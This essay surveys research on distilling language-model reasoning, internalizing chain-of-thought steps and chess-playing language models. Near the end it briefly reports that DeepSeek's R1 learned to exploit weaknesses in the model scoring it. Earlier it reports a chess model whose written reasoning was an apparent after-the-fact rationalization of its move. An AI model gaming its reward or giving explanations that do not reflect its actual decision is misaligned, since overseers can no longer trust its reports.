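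Distillation can also take less computing than reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, distillation reached 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024 in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours. In this version of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, much as DAgger's expert labels the positions that the copier reaches.

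*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small models learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning traces than from a stronger teacher's long ones.

None of these students is a test of the resource reading, because they still write the long trace. They save computation only by being smaller than the teacher, and the saving is less than the parameter counts suggest, because R1 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The student's task is also easier than a policy network's, because the student can read all the working so far when it predicts the next token of a trace, whereas a policy network has to predict the search's choice from the position alone. The nearest equivalent in chess would be a student that learned to carry out the search.

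### Answering without the trace

How much a model loses without written steps depends on the question. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models with and without them. Written steps added an average of about 60 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH collection. They added only 3 points on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, and 1 point on a set of school science questions. The models presumably weren't trained specifically to answer mathematics problems directly, so the gap may overstate the limits of a single pass.

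At least in mathematics and logic, the trace does more than report an answer the model has already reached. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to look for a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. On these problems, the probes could detect it only towards the end of the trace.

There is less evidence on how fast models improve at answering with and without written steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4. Without written steps, the score rose from 3 to 44 per cent on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but only from 2 to 4 per cent on multiplying two four-digit numbers. With written steps, it rose from 62 to 91 per cent on GSM8K and from 43 to 77 per cent on multiplication.

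The smallest model in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, scored 91.1 per cent on GSM8K with written steps, the same as the much larger GPT-4. Without them, it scored 23.1 per cent, about half of GPT-4's score. This suggests that makers of small models have improved written reasoning faster than direct answering, although the two tests used different prompts and one pair of models can't establish a trend.

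Model size may not explain direct answering either. In *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025), models had to indicate the solution to a problem by which language they replied in, so they could not write out steps. One result went against the assumption that larger models do better at this than smaller ones.

### Removing the steps during training

A model can learn to do without written reasoning steps that it once needed. The first method, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained an extra network to predict a teacher model's internal activations, which the student could use in place of the written steps.

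Deng and colleagues then found a simpler method that worked better. They first trained a model to write out the steps of a calculation before the answer. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 and then 408. They removed the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training after each removal until the model wrote only the answer.

After this training, their smallest model, GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), multiplied pairs of nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy and answered 11 times as fast as a version that wrote the steps. The same network trained only on questions and answers got none of the nine-digit problems right and only 29 per cent of the four-digit ones. It does the same amount of computation per answer with either kind of training, so it had enough capacity to multiply without written steps but couldn't learn to do so from the answers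 alone. In a test with seven-digit numbers, removing the steps twice as fast during training lowered accuracy.

This result is clear evidence against the resource reading, but only for one narrow task. For nine-digit numbers, the written steps take about 246 tokens and the answer about 19. By writing only the answer, the student uses roughly a fourteenth as many passes, and it is almost always right. Its training also needed a record of the intermediate steps, which AlphaZero's network never gets from its search.

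Word problems proved harder to internalize.

| Model | GSM8K, trained on answers only (%) | Steps gradually removed (%) | Steps written out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Writing out steps raised Mistral's score by 30 points, and the method recovered 13 of them. For Phi-3, it recovered only 3 of 46. The traces in these training data were also short, with a median of about 20 tokens, while R1's run to thousands.

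### Internalizing a modern model's reasoning

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, tried to remove much longer traces. They started with two copies of the same Qwen3 model, which can answer either with a trace or without one. The teacher copy sees the problem $x$ and a trace $z$ that led to a correct answer. The student sees only the problem. It writes a response $y$, and training reduces

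$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ \pi^T(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi^T$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, a copy that has the reasoning in its context. The researchers can also give the teacher only the first part of the reasoning. The student then has to internalize that part and may write out the rest.

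The original 4-billion-parameter model scored 94 per cent on GSM8K with a trace of some 2,300 tokens and 86 per cent without one. After training to internalize the whole trace, the student scored about 92 per cent with nearly 300 tokens, an eighth as many. That is still enough to work through a school problem in the solution itself, so although the student learned to skip the long trace, it may still have needed some written steps.

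Graph colouring gives a stricter test, because the answer is just a list. The model must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. The teacher solved 92 per cent of these problems, using about 6,000 tokens. The fully trained student used about 70 tokens and solved 12 per cent, less than the 29 per cent that the original model solved without a reasoning trace. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the reasoning for this task can't be fully internalized.

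Another of their experiments casts doubt on that conclusion. When trained only to write the teacher's correct solutions, the model solved 88.7 per cent of the same kind of problem, again with about 70 tokens. This model is the closest counterpart here to a policy network, because it learned only from the results of a slow process and nearly matched that process with a small fraction of the computation.

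That student did badly on unfamiliar problems. On graphs that needed six colours instead of three or four, it solved 11 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the teacher. It solved no GSM8K problems and kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A procedure for colouring graphs should have carried over to six colours at least partly, so the student had probably learned shortcuts that worked for the graphs in its training data.

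Internalizing only part of the trace worked best. Students that learned to do without the first 30 to 70 per cent solved 96 to 98 per cent of the ordinary graphs, more than the teacher, and wrote half to two thirds as many tokens. The best of them solved 80 per cent of the six-colour graphs. Kalwar and colleagues attribute the gain on harder graphs to practice, because the students trained on their own attempts at colouring. That can't be the whole explanation, since a student that trained the same way without internalizing anything solved only 47 per cent.

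Two other approaches produce models that write less but still run extra steps before they answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes long-to-short distillation, where a model that reasons at length supplies good solutions and a faster model learns to produce short ones. *SIM-CoT* (2025) reviews methods that replace written reasoning with internal lists of numbers.

### Chess played in words

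Chess-playing language models allow a direct comparison between learning an engine's move and learning to reason about it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of chess data. One kind contained only the engine's best move. Another contained the next four to six moves of best play, counting each side's move as one, and the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. They then trained each resulting model with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote out its reasoning and was rewarded for good answers.

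The table compares the final models with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The quality score ranks each legal move a model chose against all the legal moves available, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so random legal moves would average about 0.5.

| Main data before reinforcement learning | Legal moves (%) | Move quality | Unusual checkmates found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves | 98 | 0.82 | 5.3 |
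| Lines of best play | 93 | 0.75 | 8.5 |
| Both, one after the other | 98 | 0.83 | 14.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, no extra chess training | 94 | 0.66 | 78.3 |

The model trained on best moves played well, but its written reasoning often had little to do with the move it chose. In one example, it discussed moving its king and rooks, then played b2 to b3, which it had not mentioned. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model had in effect already settled on a move and that the text was a rationalization. If so, it chose moves much like a policy network, and the text had little effect on the choice. Deleting the text and checking whether the move stays the same would test this directly. The model trained on lines of play gave reasons that matched its moves much more often, according to ratings by gpt-oss-120b, which agreed moderately well with the researchers' own.

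The researchers used a program to turn Stockfish's tree search into sentences, including the moves Stockfish rejected. After reinforcement learning, a model trained on this text averaged 0.53 for move quality, compared with 0.71 for one trained on the same number of tokens of best-move data. Most of the text consisted of stock phrases that a model quickly memorised, and a best move takes only about four tokens, so the best-move data covered far more positions. The result therefore doesn't show that language models can't learn to search.

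The last column of the table uses positions with unusual sets of pieces, from Mészáros and colleagues' collection. The specialised models beat gpt-oss-120b at choosing ordinary moves but found few of the checkmates in these positions, while gpt-oss-120b found most of them. gpt-oss-120b is a much larger model, which confounds the comparison, but the result fits the graph-colouring one. In full games, the best specialised model also did poorly against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think this was partly because they had trained it mostly on positions from later in the game.

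They knew of no language model that played at competition level by reasoning in words. An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, has an estimated rating of about 1700, but it writes the next move without reasoning first.

### Reasoning without rules or a referee

DeepSeek tried to train a language model by tree search, in a loop like expert iteration, and gave up. It split answers into steps, used a value network to guide a search over them, and trained on the answers the search found. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position. When the researchers limited the number of continuations, the search got stuck on mediocre answers, and they could not train a value network accurate enough to keep the loop improving. Search did help a model answer questions once its training was finished.

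A language model can write a false step and build on it, whereas a chess search only reaches legal positions. DeepSeek found that its R1 model sometimes got stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. Lengthening a reasoning trace therefore improves the result less reliably than extending a chess search does, and a student model trained to predict that result may be learning a mistake.

The result of a game is clear, but the available checks on reasoning are narrower. DeepSeek trained R1 by comparing its mathematical answers with known solutions and running its programs against tests. Neither check shows that the reasoning steps were sound, and Kalwar and colleagues cite several studies in which correct answers did not depend on correct reasoning traces. For other requests, DeepSeek used a second model to score the responses, but training against these scores for too long taught R1 to exploit the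 scorer's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

Predicting the slower process is harder to define for an essay or a piece of advice than for a chess move. A chess search chooses one of about 30 moves, so a researcher can count how often a network chooses the same one. Two equally good essays may have hardly a sentence in common, so a student model could write as good an essay as its teacher's while matching almost none of the words.
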